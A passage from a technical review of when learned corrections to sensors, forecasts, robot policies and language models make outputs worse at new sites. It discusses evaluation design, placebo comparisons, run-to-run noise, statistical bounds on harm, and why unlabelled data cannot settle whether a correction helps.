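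#### Five places in one laboratory

Yun and colleagues measured the effect of relocation over a much shorter distance. In their laboratory benchmark, they trained a calibration network under three conditions. In the first, every location had its own reference sensor. In the second, they trained the network on cheap-sensor readings from all five locations but reference readings from only one. In the third, they trained it only on data from one location and then ran it at the other four.

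The table gives the RMSE under each condition. The last column is calculated by taking the absolute difference between the cheap and reference sensors' published six-month averages at each location, then averaging over the five locations.

| Variable | Own reference | One shared reference | Location unseen | Average raw offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide (ppm) | 4.80 | 4.69 | 7.56 | 2.6 |
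| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | 8.65 | 8.45 | 9.68 | 25.6 |
| Temperature (°C) | 2.11 | 4.30 | 4.51 | 1.5 |
| Relative humidity (percentage points) | 4.89 | 6.78 | 8.21 | 0.6 |
| Particles below 1 µm (µg/m³) | 8.34 | 8.74 | 8.85 | 3.0 |

Yun and colleagues report that the error rose from the second condition to the third by between 1.3%, for particles, and 61.2%, for carbon monoxide. These increases measure the effect of never having seen the location's cheap-sensor readings, but not the effect of having no reference sensor there. For temperature, the increase is only 5%, but the error at an unseen location is more than twice the error with a local reference. Small differences between the conditions mean little, since the carbon monoxide error was slightly lower with a shared reference than with a local one.

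The benchmark does not give the RMSE of the raw sensors, so it does not show directly whether the calibration did harm. But a sensor's RMSE over any period is at least as large as its average offset, so the raw RMSE for carbon dioxide must have averaged at least 25.6 ppm over the six months, compared with 9.68 ppm for the transferred calibration. The calibration therefore helped for carbon dioxide, unless the sensors behaved very differently in the final weeks, which supplied the test data.

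For the other four variables, the average offset in the raw readings is smaller than the calibrated error, so calibration could have helped or done harm. The raw temperature readings, for example, were 1.5 °C too high on average, while the calibrated readings at unseen locations had a typical error of 4.5 °C. The raw readings would have been better unless they also scattered widely around their average offset. The reference values are uncertain too. The reference for particles is a PMS7003, a low-cost optical sensor closely related to the type that Denver's programme and PurpleAir correct.

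#### The PurpleAir formula in dust

The national PurpleAir correction offers a clearer case of harm, because its formula shows exactly when it goes wrong. With raw reading f and relative humidity H in percent, the correction is

c = 5.71 − 0.48f − 0.085H

The correction lowers the reading whenever c is negative, which happens above about 3 µg/m³ at 50% humidity and above about 10 µg/m³ at 10% humidity. In dust, the raw reading is already far too low, so lowering it increases the error.

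In very dry air, the formula raises the lowest readings, which helps a little. But c can never exceed 5.71 µg/m³, because both of the other terms can only reduce it. The dust hour in the earlier example needed an increase of 39. No combination of raw reading and humidity could have produced it, so this failure does not depend on an unlucky fit at one site. (In clean, humid air, the same formula can return a negative concentration.)

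Average scores can hide this. In the earlier example, the gain from one smoke hour outweighs the harm from four dust hours, so correction could improve a town's readings on average over a year and still make them worse in every dust storm. The network has several thousand sites, and there is no record of how often dust affects those without monitors.

### Harm against the base output, or only a rise in error

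These studies answer different questions, depending on where they tested the correction and what they compared it with.

| Study | Test settings | Compared with the base output? | Share of settings made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos | Withheld stations | Yes | Group averages only |
| Frame and colleagues, main test | Training basins, other years | Yes | 12% by NSE |
| Taccari and colleagues | Training basins, later years | Yes, with the model before fine-tuning | 22.7% by more than 0.1 in KGE′ |
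| deSouza and colleagues | Five sites, each left out in turn | Yes | Varies with method and fitting period; only five sites |
| Yun and colleagues | Unseen places in one room | No | Unknown |

None of these studies shows what share of new sites a corrector will harm. The two with large counts of harmed settings tested basins that had supplied training data. Lakatos tested many unseen stations but reports averages, and Denver has too few monitored sites for a reliable percentage. It would be wrong to apply the 12% or 22.7% to ungauged rivers, where the share could well be higher.

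A study that withholds stations already has the observations to compare the corrected forecast with the raw one at each station. With little extra work, it could often report the share of stations that correction made worse and the size of the worst losses. The "spatial gap" that Sun and colleagues use is the drop in NSE between gauged and ungauged basins, which measures lost accuracy but doesn't show whether correction did worse than no correction.

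Improving on the base output is also weak evidence of skill when that output is poor. *Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing* (2026) estimates flood depth at points where surveyors later recorded the high-water level. The usual calculation subtracts ground elevation from water-surface elevation, so any error in a satellite elevation map becomes an error in depth. A learned model reduced the mean error from 1.04 to 0.57 m at 575 points in floods not used for training, but predicting the median depth of the training data at every point also gave an error of 0.57 m. The model had avoided the elevation error by making little use of absolute terrain height, and its predictions did not distinguish deep water from shallow at those points.

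## Telling harm from chance before deployment

Developers can find harm most easily before deployment, while they still have labels. A valid test withholds whole settings from training and scores both the corrected and uncorrected outputs, as Lakatos did with weather stations. It also needs an estimate of how much the scores vary without correction, because some cases will get worse by chance.

### Withholding whole settings

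When developers hold back random rows of data, most test cases closely resemble training cases. *Beyond Group Splits* (2026) measures how this affects predictions of an avocado's remaining shelf life from photographs. With a random split, photographs of the same avocado could appear in both the training and test sets, and the mean error was 1.76 days. Withholding whole avocados raised it to 2.30 days, and withholding an entire storage regime raised it to 3.60. A shop that photographs new fruit stored under conditions covered by the training data should therefore expect an error of about 2.3 days, and one that stores fruit in a new way should expect more. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises developers to decide what will be new at deployment, such as a patient, a device or a hospital, before they choose the split.

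The withheld unit can be an operating condition instead of a place. For leak detection in pipelines that carry gas and liquid together, *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) withholds whole combinations of gas and liquid speed. Recordings at the same speeds resemble each other far more than recordings made seconds apart at different speeds.

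A random split can make a useless model look useful. In *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated*, Soliman (2026) fitted a regression that uses IQ to predict how much people move their heads in a brain scanner, with data from 935 people at 19 sites. When Soliman withheld each site in turn, the regression's predictions were worse at all 19 than using the withheld site's own average. Soliman attributes the positive scores from random splits to site information leaking into the test data. The regression isn't a corrector, and a site's own average is a demanding baseline because it is unknown at a site without labels. Sites also differ in how much people move overall, so the result does not prove that IQ and motion are unrelated within each site.

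Withholding a period of time can mislead in a different way. A free-running climate simulation has its own sequence of warm and cold years, which does not match the real one. Suppose the simulated average temperature is m₁ in the calibration period and m₂ in the test period, and the observed averages are o₁ and o₂. A simple corrector adds o₁ − m₁, so the error that remains in the test period is

(m₂ − m₁) − (o₂ − o₁)

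When a bias-corrected climate simulation is cross-validated against observations, the simulation's original bias cancels out. The remaining error is the difference between the simulated and observed changes from the calibration period to the validation period. *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading* (Maraun and Widmann, 2018) shows that this difference depends mainly on natural variability, so a sensible correction can fail the test and a poor one can pass. The paper recommends checking temporal, spatial and physical features that the correction was not fitted to. Weather forecasts are less affected by this problem because each one can be compared with the actual weather on the day it predicted.

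### Scoring both outputs on the same cases

*Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (Kishore, 2026) describes a corrector that adjusts the scores from which a frozen language model picks each next word. On a 60-question exam, the base model answered 7 questions correctly and the corrected model answered 32, but all 60 questions appeared word for word in the corrector's training data. A second exam of 120 questions mostly added phrases such as "Can you answer:" to the originals. The corrected model answered 52 of these correctly, but Kishore did not run the base model on them, so the gain is unknown. Kishore states that neither exam tests the corrector on unfamiliar questions.

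Kishore also reports that the corrector fixed 53.3% of the base model's errors, but that figure is 32 out of 60, the share of all questions answered correctly after correction. The base model made 53 errors. The corrector fixed between 25 of them (47%), if it kept all 7 of the base model's correct answers, and 32 (60%), if it spoiled all 7. Finding the exact number requires comparing the answers before and after correction, question by question.

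The evidence on harm has the same gap. On two general benchmarks of 200 questions each, the corrected model got the same scores as the base model, 125 on one and 144 on the other. Kishore concludes that there was no measurable degradation. The totals on a benchmark would match if the corrector changed no answers, but also if it made ten right answers wrong and corrected ten others. In the second case, the 95% interval for the net effect would run from about −4 to +4 percentage points. The benchmarks could still reveal severe harm. A model trained with a different method, which puts small trainable additions inside its layers, answered 50 of the 60 exam questions correctly, but its score on one benchmark fell from 125 to 64.

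### A robot corrector tested against a placebo

In medicine, a placebo group shows how many patients would have recovered without the drug. Sheng and colleagues applied the same idea to the robot takeover module described earlier. They used four simulated tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, rotating a QR code, placing one object to the left of another, and placing one object to the right of another. For each task, they ran 324 starting scenes three times with the corrector and three times without it, giving 972 pairs of episodes per task and 3,888 in all. The placebo was a re-run of the base policy on the same scene. They wrote down the sample sizes and decision rules before running the test scenes.

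The placebo was necessary because the policy samples randomly. Across three uncorrected runs of each scene, outcomes differed in 39–60% of scenes, depending on the task. When the researchers also fixed the policy's random numbers, each of 100 hammer scenes gave the same outcome all three times, so the simulator was not the source of the variation.

#### Rescue, breakage and the net effect

Let b be the base policy's success rate. The rescue rate ρ is the share of failed base episodes that succeed with the corrector, and the breakage rate β is the share of successful ones that fail with it. The corrected policy succeeds in the base successes it does not break and the base failures it rescues, so its success rate is b(1 − β) + ρ(1 − b). Subtracting b gives

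net effect = ρ(1 − b) − βb

With a loss of 0 for success and 1 for failure, this is the average gain. For the hammer task, b is 0.54, ρ is 0.635 and β is 0.291, so the net effect is 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54 = 0.292 − 0.157 = 0.135. This matches the measured improvement of 13.5 percentage points.

The table gives the rates for all four tasks, with the placebo's rates in brackets. The intervals come from resampling whole scenes, because repeated runs of one scene are not independent.

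| Task | Base success | Rescue (placebo) | Breakage (placebo) | Net effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 54.0% | 63.5% (43.2%) | 29.1% (36.8%) | +13.5 (+9.4 to +17.7) |
| Rotate QR code | 60.8% | 40.7% (43.3%) | 25.2% (27.9%) | +0.6 (−2.9 to +4.2) |
| Place left | 38.3% | 22.5% (20.8%) | 30.4% (33.6%) | +2.3 (−1.0 to +5.6) |
| Place right | 34.0% | 21.5% (21.5%) | 44.2% (41.8%) | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.5) |

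A plain re-run (the placebo column) rescued 43.2% of failed hammer episodes. A re-run with the corrector rescued 63.5%, so the corrector can be credited with about 20 points. The placebo matters just as much for judging harm. On the place-right task, 44% of successes became failures when re-run with the corrector, but almost as many did in a plain re-run.

A re-run has no net effect on average, because both runs use the same policy. The hammer figures confirm this, since 0.432 × 0.46 and 0.368 × 0.54 both equal 0.199. Subtracting the placebo therefore leaves the net effect at 13.5 points and changes only how we divide it between extra rescues and fewer breakages.

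On the other three tasks, the researchers detected no net effect. That doesn't rule out small harm, since the interval for the place-right task includes a loss of 4.3 points. Pooling all four tasks gives a gain of 3.9 points with an interval that excludes zero, but without the hammer task the gain is only 0.7 points.

#### Simpler and more elaborate alternatives

On the hammer task, Sheng and colleagues also tried a script that moves the arm back to where it was 120 steps earlier. This scripted retreat raised success by 14.9 points with the same stall monitor and by 15.3 points with a fixed timer instead. A second round of tests again found no detectable difference between the script and the corrector, though the results did not consistently meet the researchers' standard for equivalence. Pausing the arm or sending it a constant action changed success by less than two points. The gain therefore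 seems to come from moving the arm back, with no detectable benefit from learning.

A planner that reads the exact state of the simulation, which the corrector can't see, did much worse. The corrector had learned from this planner's rescues. When the planner took over at every alarm, the success rate fell by about 15 points, and more than half of the runs that would have succeeded without it failed. The researchers did not save the paired results for this condition, so they treat only the direction as reliable. A planner that often fails can still supply useful training examples, because developers can discard the failures.

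The identity also gives the value of restarting after a failure. A system that could recognise a failed episode and reset the scene would rescue 43.2% of failures and break no successes, for a net gain of 0.432 × 0.46, or about 20 percentage points. Nobody tested this, and resetting the objects may be impossible outside a simulator.

#### How well a short test predicts the result

The net effect is positive when ρ/β exceeds b/(1 − b). Sheng and colleagues suggest estimating these ratios from 324 pairs before deployment. On the first 324 hammer pairs, ρ/β was 1.84 and the threshold was 1.08, correctly predicting a benefit from the corrector. On the first 324 QR code pairs, ρ/β was 1.31, well below the threshold of 1.72, but on all 972 pairs it was 1.61, slightly above the threshold of 1.55. Net effects predicted from the first third of the scenes differed from the results on the rest by up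 to 7.9 points. A test of this size can identify a large benefit but not a small benefit or small harm.

The corrected and uncorrected runs also have to take place together. Over eleven launches of identical code on the same hammer scenes, the base success rate varied by up to 14.5 points, more than sampling alone would explain. Attempts to identify the cause failed. A corrector tested one week against a base score from another could appear to help or hurt by that much even if it had no effect.

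The corrector had trained on examples from all four tasks, and only the test scenes were new. The results therefore do not show how it would perform on an unseen task. They also come from one policy in one simulator, with no tests on a physical robot.

### How much results change when nothing changes

Language models can also give different answers between runs, even on their most predictable setting. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, without further training, twice on 200 mathematics problems, taking the top-ranked word at each step. Between the two runs, the model appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain the ability to solve six. Much of this variation came from how servers process several requests at once. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

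On a harder set of 1,163 problems, chosen because the model solved each about half the time, 18.9% of the verdicts changed between single runs. When Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem and counted a change only if the success rate clearly shifted, about 0.8% changed. Repeated sampling can show which individual cases got worse.

It also revealed real losses. After one form of self-training, the model's mean accuracy on the harder set rose by 5.6 points, but 106 problems went from solved to unsolved. A model without self-training, evaluated the same number of times, typically lost 8 problems this way. Self-training changes the model's weights, so this case, like the fine-tuned river model, is related to correction but not strictly an example of it.

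An estimate of the noise is unreliable if it comes from too few runs. Xu and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate of one of their statistics by comparing the untrained model with itself. A single comparison gave an estimate of zero, but 110 comparisons gave 5.8%. They found that four baseline runs were too few for a stable estimate of this rate and that about nine were enough.

AI agents that fix software bugs show similar variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each agent ten times on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The noise can be larger with fewer tasks. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), ten evaluations of one unchanged agent on 20 games differed from each other by 4.7 points on average. The number of runs needed to detect an effect grows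 with the inverse square of its size. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

Many base models, such as river simulators, give the same output every time, so re-running them reveals no noise. But the results still depend on which days happen to fall in the test period. If predictions for a basin got worse overall, developers can divide the period into blocks of several weeks and check whether the predictions got worse in most of them. They can also retrain the corrector with different random seeds, as Taccari and colleagues did.

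### What twenty harmless settings prove

Suppose a corrector does no harm in any of 20 withheld settings. If it harms a share p of all settings, and the 20 are a random sample of them, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is 13.9%. With 95% confidence, then, the corrector may still harm up to 13.9% of unseen settings. For n settings the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

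| Withheld settings, none harmed | Upper limit on the harmed share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One harmed setting among the 20 raises the limit to 21.6%. The limit depends on the number of settings, so more rows from the same 20 do not lower it. Extra rows do make the verdict on each setting more reliable, which matters because the formula assumes that the test detects every harmed setting. If it detects only half of them, the limit after finding no harm in 20 settings is 28%. The limit does not measure severity, so the error in a single unseen setting could still be very large.

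Choosing among correctors weakens the evidence further. A corrector that harms 10% of settings has a 12% chance of passing a test on 20 settings. If a developer tries ten such correctors and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 73%. Results from the same settings will not be fully independent, but the chosen corrector still needs to be tested on new settings. In the robot study, the pooled gain was 6.9 points on the scenes used for development and 3.9 on new ones.

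The 20 settings must also resemble those where the corrector will run. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) calls for evaluations that match the places where people will use the predictions, instead of a standard random or spatial split. Withholding distant regions could make the test too hard if every new site will lie between existing ones, or too easy if the new sites have a kind of pollution that no test site had. Methods that certify a corrector by counting each setting as one observation also depend on this resemblance. Finding no harm at 299 smoky sites would support a 1% limit on the share of smoky sites that the PurpleAir formula harms, but it would not support any limit for dusty sites.

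## What unlabelled data can and cannot show

At a site without labels, an operator has the inputs, the base outputs and the corrections, often for thousands of cases. Unless the operator assumes something about how the site relates to the training sites, they cannot tell from these records whether the correction helps or harms. They can, however, use the records to put an upper bound on the harm.

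### Two worlds with identical records

Suppose a corrector adjusts temperature forecasts for a mountain pass that has no thermometer. Imagine two worlds with the same inputs, base forecasts f and corrections c. In the helpful world, the true temperature is always f + c, so the corrected forecast is perfect. In the harmful world, it is always f − c, so the correction doubles the error. The table shows one hour in each world, in °C.

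| | Helpful world | Harmful world |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecast, f | 10 | 10 |
| Correction, c | +2 | +2 |
| Corrected forecast, f + c | 12 | 12 |
| Truth, y | 12 | 8 |
| Size of the base error | 2 | 2 |
| Size of the corrected error | 0 | 4 |
| Gain (squared error) | 4 | −12 |

The argument that nobody can tell these worlds apart without labels has four steps:

1. A rule without labels from the pass can use only the inputs, base forecasts and corrections there, together with labelled data from other places.
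2. All of these are the same in both worlds.
3. The rule therefore gives the same answer in both. If it uses random numbers, it gives each answer with the same probability in both.
4. The correction helps in one world and harms in the other, so any answer is wrong in one of them.

An alarm that has a 90% probability of going off in the harmful world is equally likely to go off in the helpful one. A longer record does not change this. Nor does a more elaborate signal, such as the disagreement between several models, because it is still a function of the same records. Knowing the size of the base model's errors would not help either, because the base forecast misses by 2 °C in both worlds, and the operator would need to know the direction of the miss.

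Pham and colleagues prove a version of this for frozen classifiers. They compare two possible worlds that have identical unlabelled data but a different label for every case, so the best possible prediction also differs between the worlds. Their proof also covers paired data, in which the same case appears once with all its inputs and once with only some, such as an ECG with twelve leads and then with three.

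### What the formal results assume and prove

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, study when a classifier's accuracy in a new setting can be determined without labels from that setting. They assume the operator knows the full joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and the full distribution of inputs in the new setting, which is the most an operator could know without new labels. They prove that this information determines the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if it also determines the probability of each label given each input in the new setting.

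If the data determine the probability of each label given the input, they also determine a classifier's accuracy, which can be calculated from those probabilities. To show the converse, suppose that two sets of probabilities, P and Q, both fit the data but differ for some inputs. A classifier that predicts, on those inputs, whichever of two labels is less likely under P than under Q will make more errors under P, so the data do not determine its accuracy.

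The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two sets, so it does not show that every classifier's accuracy is unknowable. The differences between P and Q could cancel out for some classifiers. The theorem is also about the accuracy of one model, whereas harm is a difference between two. The two-world argument applies directly to harm. When a correction changes a yes-or-no prediction, either the old answer or the new one is right, and unlabelled data do not show which.

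Any method for estimating accuracy without labels therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, even if its developers don't state it. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, which puts a threshold on the classifier's confidence.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of one. For every class, the set should contain the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. They too assume full knowledge of the training distribution and the new inputs, and they allow any relation between inputs and labels in the new setting.

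Their proof also compares two worlds. Suppose that 20% of the new inputs lie in a region A, where the classifier gives class k poor scores, and that another 5% belong to class k but lie outside A. In one world, every case in A belongs to class k. A rule that covers 90% of class k must then include k in at least 87.5% of its sets for A. In the other world, no case in A belongs to class k, but the rule includes k just as often, which adds at least 0.175 useless labels to the average set.

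The proposition still allows coverage without labels. For example, a rule that always returns every label covers every class, but its output is uninformative. Correctors have a similar trade-off, since an operator can rule out harm by never applying the correction but then loses all the gain.

Han and colleagues present this as a worst case. In their experiments on real shifts, calibrating each class on old labels often improved coverage of the worst-covered classes, but it did almost nothing when they moved an action-recognition model to a different collection of recordings. There, sets meant to contain the true label 90% of the time contained it about half the time. They do not know what kind of shift caused this.

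### Is the harmful world contrived?

By the gain formula, a correction does harm if the site needs less than half of it. For example, if the pass needs 0.8 °C and the corrector adds 2 °C, the forecast gets worse, but the records are the same as if the pass had needed the full 2 °C. The harmful world is therefore plausible, even though a trained corrector is unlikely to be exactly wrong in every case.

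The relation between inputs and truth also changes in practice, as it does for the PurpleAir formula in dust. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that such changes are common in tabular data because the tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. The changes are less of a problem in image recognition, where people tend to label similar pictures consistently.

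Labelled results from other sites can lower the estimated probability that the correction does harm at the pass. If it harmed 10% of comparable withheld sites, 10% is a reasonable starting estimate. If the records from the pass would be equally likely at a helped site and a harmed one, the estimate stays at 10%, however long the records are. If harmed sites tended to have unusual inputs, the records can change the estimate, but only if we assume that the same pattern holds at the pass.

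Anyone who dismisses the harmful world therefore has to state the assumption that rules it out, usually covariate shift, label shift or a bound on how much the settings can differ.

### Assumptions that would settle the question

#### Covariate shift with overlapping inputs

Under covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes, so the operator can reweight the training cases to match the new site. A training case with input x gets the weight

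w(x) = frequency of x at the new site / frequency of x in training

The average of weight times gain over the training cases then estimates the gain at the new site. Suppose a sensor correction has a gain of +6 in dry hours and −4 in humid hours, and 90% of the training hours were dry. The average gain in training is 5. At a coastal site where 80% of hours are humid, humid hours get a weight of 8 and dry hours a weight of about 0.22. The estimated gain there is 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 6 = −2, so the operator can detect the harm without any labels from the coast.

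Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 independent training hours, these weights leave about as much information as 155 equally weighted hours would.

The method also needs overlap: every kind of input at the new site must occur in training. If the coast has fog that no training site had, there are no foggy hours to reweight. Overlap matters for learning too. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied what it takes to learn a predictor for a new setting from old labels and new unlabelled inputs. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), covariate shift is not enough, even if some available predictor would do well in both settings. When the inputs are too different, the learned predictor can still be wrong more than half the time.

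Adding relevant inputs to the corrector makes covariate shift more plausible at the coast, but it also makes overlap harder to achieve because the training data must cover more combinations of input values.

#### Label shift

Under label shift, the mix of true classes changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose a base classifier calls a group of patients healthy, and a corrector changes the answer to "ill" whenever a blood marker is positive. At the training hospital, half of these patients were actually ill. The marker was positive in 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones, so eight out of nine patients with a positive marker were ill. At a new clinic, 135 out of 1,000 such patients have a positive marker.

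| Assumption | Positives who are ill | Positives who are healthy | Effect of the correction on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 120 | 15 | +10.5 points |
| Label shift | 40 | 95 | −5.5 points |

Under covariate shift, eight out of nine positives are still ill. Under label shift, the marker is still positive in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so 135 positives among 1,000 patients would mean that only 50 are ill. The same unlabelled data therefore imply a large benefit under one assumption and harm under the other. Garg and colleagues give a similar example for the error rate of a single classifier.

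Label shift is plausible if the illness raises the marker in the same way everywhere, and covariate shift is more plausible if the marker measures something that causes the illness. For an air sensor, label shift would mean that a given true concentration produces the same readings everywhere. Dust also violates this assumption, because the sensor responds less to dust than to the same concentration of smoke.

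Users often do not know which of these shifts they face, and both can happen at once, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) point out in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. They propose a more general assumption, sparse joint shift, under which the labels and a few features may change together, but the other features keep the same distribution given the label and those few features. In their example, more customers leave a company in some states and fewer in others, while those who leave in any one state look much as they did before. Under this assumption, unlabelled data are sufficient to determine performance if the other features differ enough between classes. This condition cannot hold if more than half of the features are allowed to change.

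#### A bounded density ratio

An operator can also assume that no combination of input and truth is more than B times as common at the new site as in training. The average gain at the new site then cannot be lower than the average over the 1/B of training cases with the lowest gains, though the assumption does not determine the exact gain. Han and colleagues list a bound of this kind among the assumptions their impossibility result does not cover.

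In the sensor example, B = 2 means averaging over the worst half of the training hours, which are the humid 10% and another 40% that were dry. This gives a floor of +4. With B = 5 the floor is +1, and above B = 6 it is negative, so the assumption no longer rules out harm. If the training data contained almost no dust, low readings at high concentrations would be far more common in a dust storm than in training, so B would have to be very large and the floor would be useless.

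### Why the data cannot confirm these assumptions

Unlabelled data can sometimes contradict an assumption. If 90% of the clinic's patients had a positive marker, the shift could not be label shift, because with label shift only 80% would have a positive marker even if every patient were ill. At the coast, humid hours are eight times as common as in training, so B must be at least 8. An operator can also check whether the deployment inputs overlap with the training inputs.

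An assumption can pass these checks and still be false. The 135 positives at the clinic are consistent with both covariate shift and label shift. If the inputs overlap, unlabelled data cannot rule out covariate shift, because any mix of inputs could occur with an unchanged relation between inputs and truth. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that checking this relation requires labelled data from both settings. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) compares the problem to unmeasured confounding in medicine, where researchers who only observe patients cannot prove that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

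The same limit applies to changes over time. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) notes that if the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic calculated from them, even if the outcomes change. A monitor that reads only inputs would therefore miss the change in outcomes.

Operators can still ask how wrong an assumption would have to be to change their decision. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) does this for prediction sets by adding a term for the departure from covariate shift and recalculating the sets for chosen values of it. For a corrector that always adds 2, suppose reweighting suggests that the correct adjustment at the new site averages 1.75, which implies a gain of 3. The corrector does harm only if the true average is below 1, so the estimate would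 have to be too high by more than 0.75. Someone who knows the site may be able to judge whether an unrecorded factor could have an effect that large.

### What holds under any shift

The size of the corrections limits the harm they can do, and an operator can calculate it without labels. Let E be the base model's RMSE at a site and C the root mean square of the corrections there, which is the square root of the average of c². Then

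corrected RMSE ≤ E + C

This follows from expanding the average of (e − c)² into E² − 2 × average(ce) + C². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of ce is at least −EC, so the expression is at most E² + 2EC + C², which is (E + C)².

The harmful world attains this bound. There, e = −c in every case, so E equals C and the corrected RMSE is 2C. The PurpleAir example in dust also attains it. The raw reading was 39 µg/m³ too low, and the correction lowered it by another 6 µg/m³, making the error 45 µg/m³.

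If C is 0.5 °C, the correction raises the RMSE by at most 0.5 °C, whatever the base model's RMSE, E. The mean squared error can rise by up to 2EC + C², which depends on E. This limit is 1.25 °C² when E is 1 °C and 5.25 °C² when E is 5 °C.

The bound holds for any list of errors and corrections, so it needs no assumption about the shift. It covers only the cases used to calculate C, so future cases need a new calculation. It also holds for each site separately, and an operator should calculate C for each one because C can be small for a whole network even when a single site has very large corrections. In a running simulation, where a correction also changes later states, c has to be the full difference between a corrected run and an uncorrected one.

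The same expansion shows that the corrected RMSE is at least the difference between E and C, so a correction cannot lower the RMSE by more than C. The PurpleAir formula lowered it from 8 to 3 µg/m³ across the US data, so C was at least 5 µg/m³ there. If the corrections are just as large at a new site, the bound allows the RMSE to rise by 5 µg/m³ or more. A corrector that greatly lowers the RMSE must make large corrections, and the bound cannot be tight for corrections of that size.

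If the operator knows an upper bound on the base model's error, very large corrections can be enough to show harm. When C is more than twice E, the corrected RMSE must be higher than E. The same rule holds for mean absolute error and the average size of the corrections. At the station in Trotta's data with invalid weather inputs, the corrections averaged 22 mm per day in size. Anyone who knew that the satellite estimate's mean absolute error there was below 11 mm per day could have concluded, without labels from the station, that the corrections made the estimate worse.

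A corrector can lower a classifier's accuracy by at most the share of predictions it changes, because each unchanged prediction is as right or wrong as before. If a corrector changes 4% of predictions and the base accuracy is 90%, the corrected accuracy is at least 86%. At the clinic, the corrector changes 13.5% of predictions, so accuracy could rise or fall by up to 13.5 points. Similarly, a takeover module can lower a robot's success rate by at most the share of episodes in which it takes over.

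These limits do not apply to every loss. Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability, so it cannot lower accuracy, but it can make the stated probabilities much worse. Under log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class, lowering that probability from 1% to 0.01%, a change of less than one percentage point, doubles the loss from 4.6 to 9.2. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

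When performance is measured by squared error or accuracy, an operator can decide in advance how much harm to risk, then cap the size of the corrections or limit how many predictions they change. Either limit also gives up some of the gain at sites that need large corrections.

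## Warning signs in inputs, corrections and physical laws

Unlabelled records can contain signs that often accompany large errors. The inputs or corrections may be unlike those in training, or the corrected output may break a physical law. Unlabelled records alone cannot show whether a correction helps, so developers have to check at labelled sites how often each sign coincides with harm.

Suppose a corrector harms 10% of withheld sites, and an alarm goes off at 60% of the harmed sites and 20% of the others. After an alarm, the probability of harm is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. Without one, it is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.72), or about 5%. This alarm would help an operator decide where to install a reference monitor first, even though three out of four alarms would be false. The percentages apply to a new site only if the relationship between alarms and harm is the same there as at the withheld sites.

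### Unfamiliar inputs

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a dissimilarity index for models that make predictions across a map. The index is the distance from a new location to the nearest training point, divided by the average distance between training points. Both distances are measured between the points' input values, after the inputs have been put on a common scale and weighted. In one of the paper's illustrations, the nearest point is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07.

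To set the cut-off, developers calculate the index for each training point, using only neighbours from other cross-validation folds. *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for assessing spatial models, defines the cut-off as the 75th percentile of these values plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.2 and 0.4, the cut-off is 0.7. Locations below the cut-off form the "area of applicability". Outside this area, errors are likely to be larger than those in testing.

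If each fold is a whole site, the cut-off reflects how much sites differ. With random folds, most training hours have a close neighbour from their own site, so the cut-off shrinks and almost any new site looks unfamiliar.

The index also depends only on the single nearest training point. One foggy hour in the training data could place every similar foggy hour inside the area of applicability, even though the corrector has learned almost nothing about fog. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore adds a count of the training points within the cut-off distance.

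Two-sample tests compare whole sets of inputs instead of single cases. For one input, such as humidity, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in training and deployment. With 1,000 independent hours from each set, a gap above about 0.06 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For many inputs at once, developers can train a classifier to tell training cases from deployment cases. If it does clearly better than chance on held-out cases, the two sets differ.

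The two methods miss different problems. In the earlier coastal example, humid hours rose from 10% to 80% and the correction became harmful. A distance measure would not detect this shift if each humid hour had close neighbours in the training data, but the gap between the humidity distributions would be at least 0.7. One very unusual hour among 1,000 could be very far from the training data, but it can change that gap by at most 0.001.

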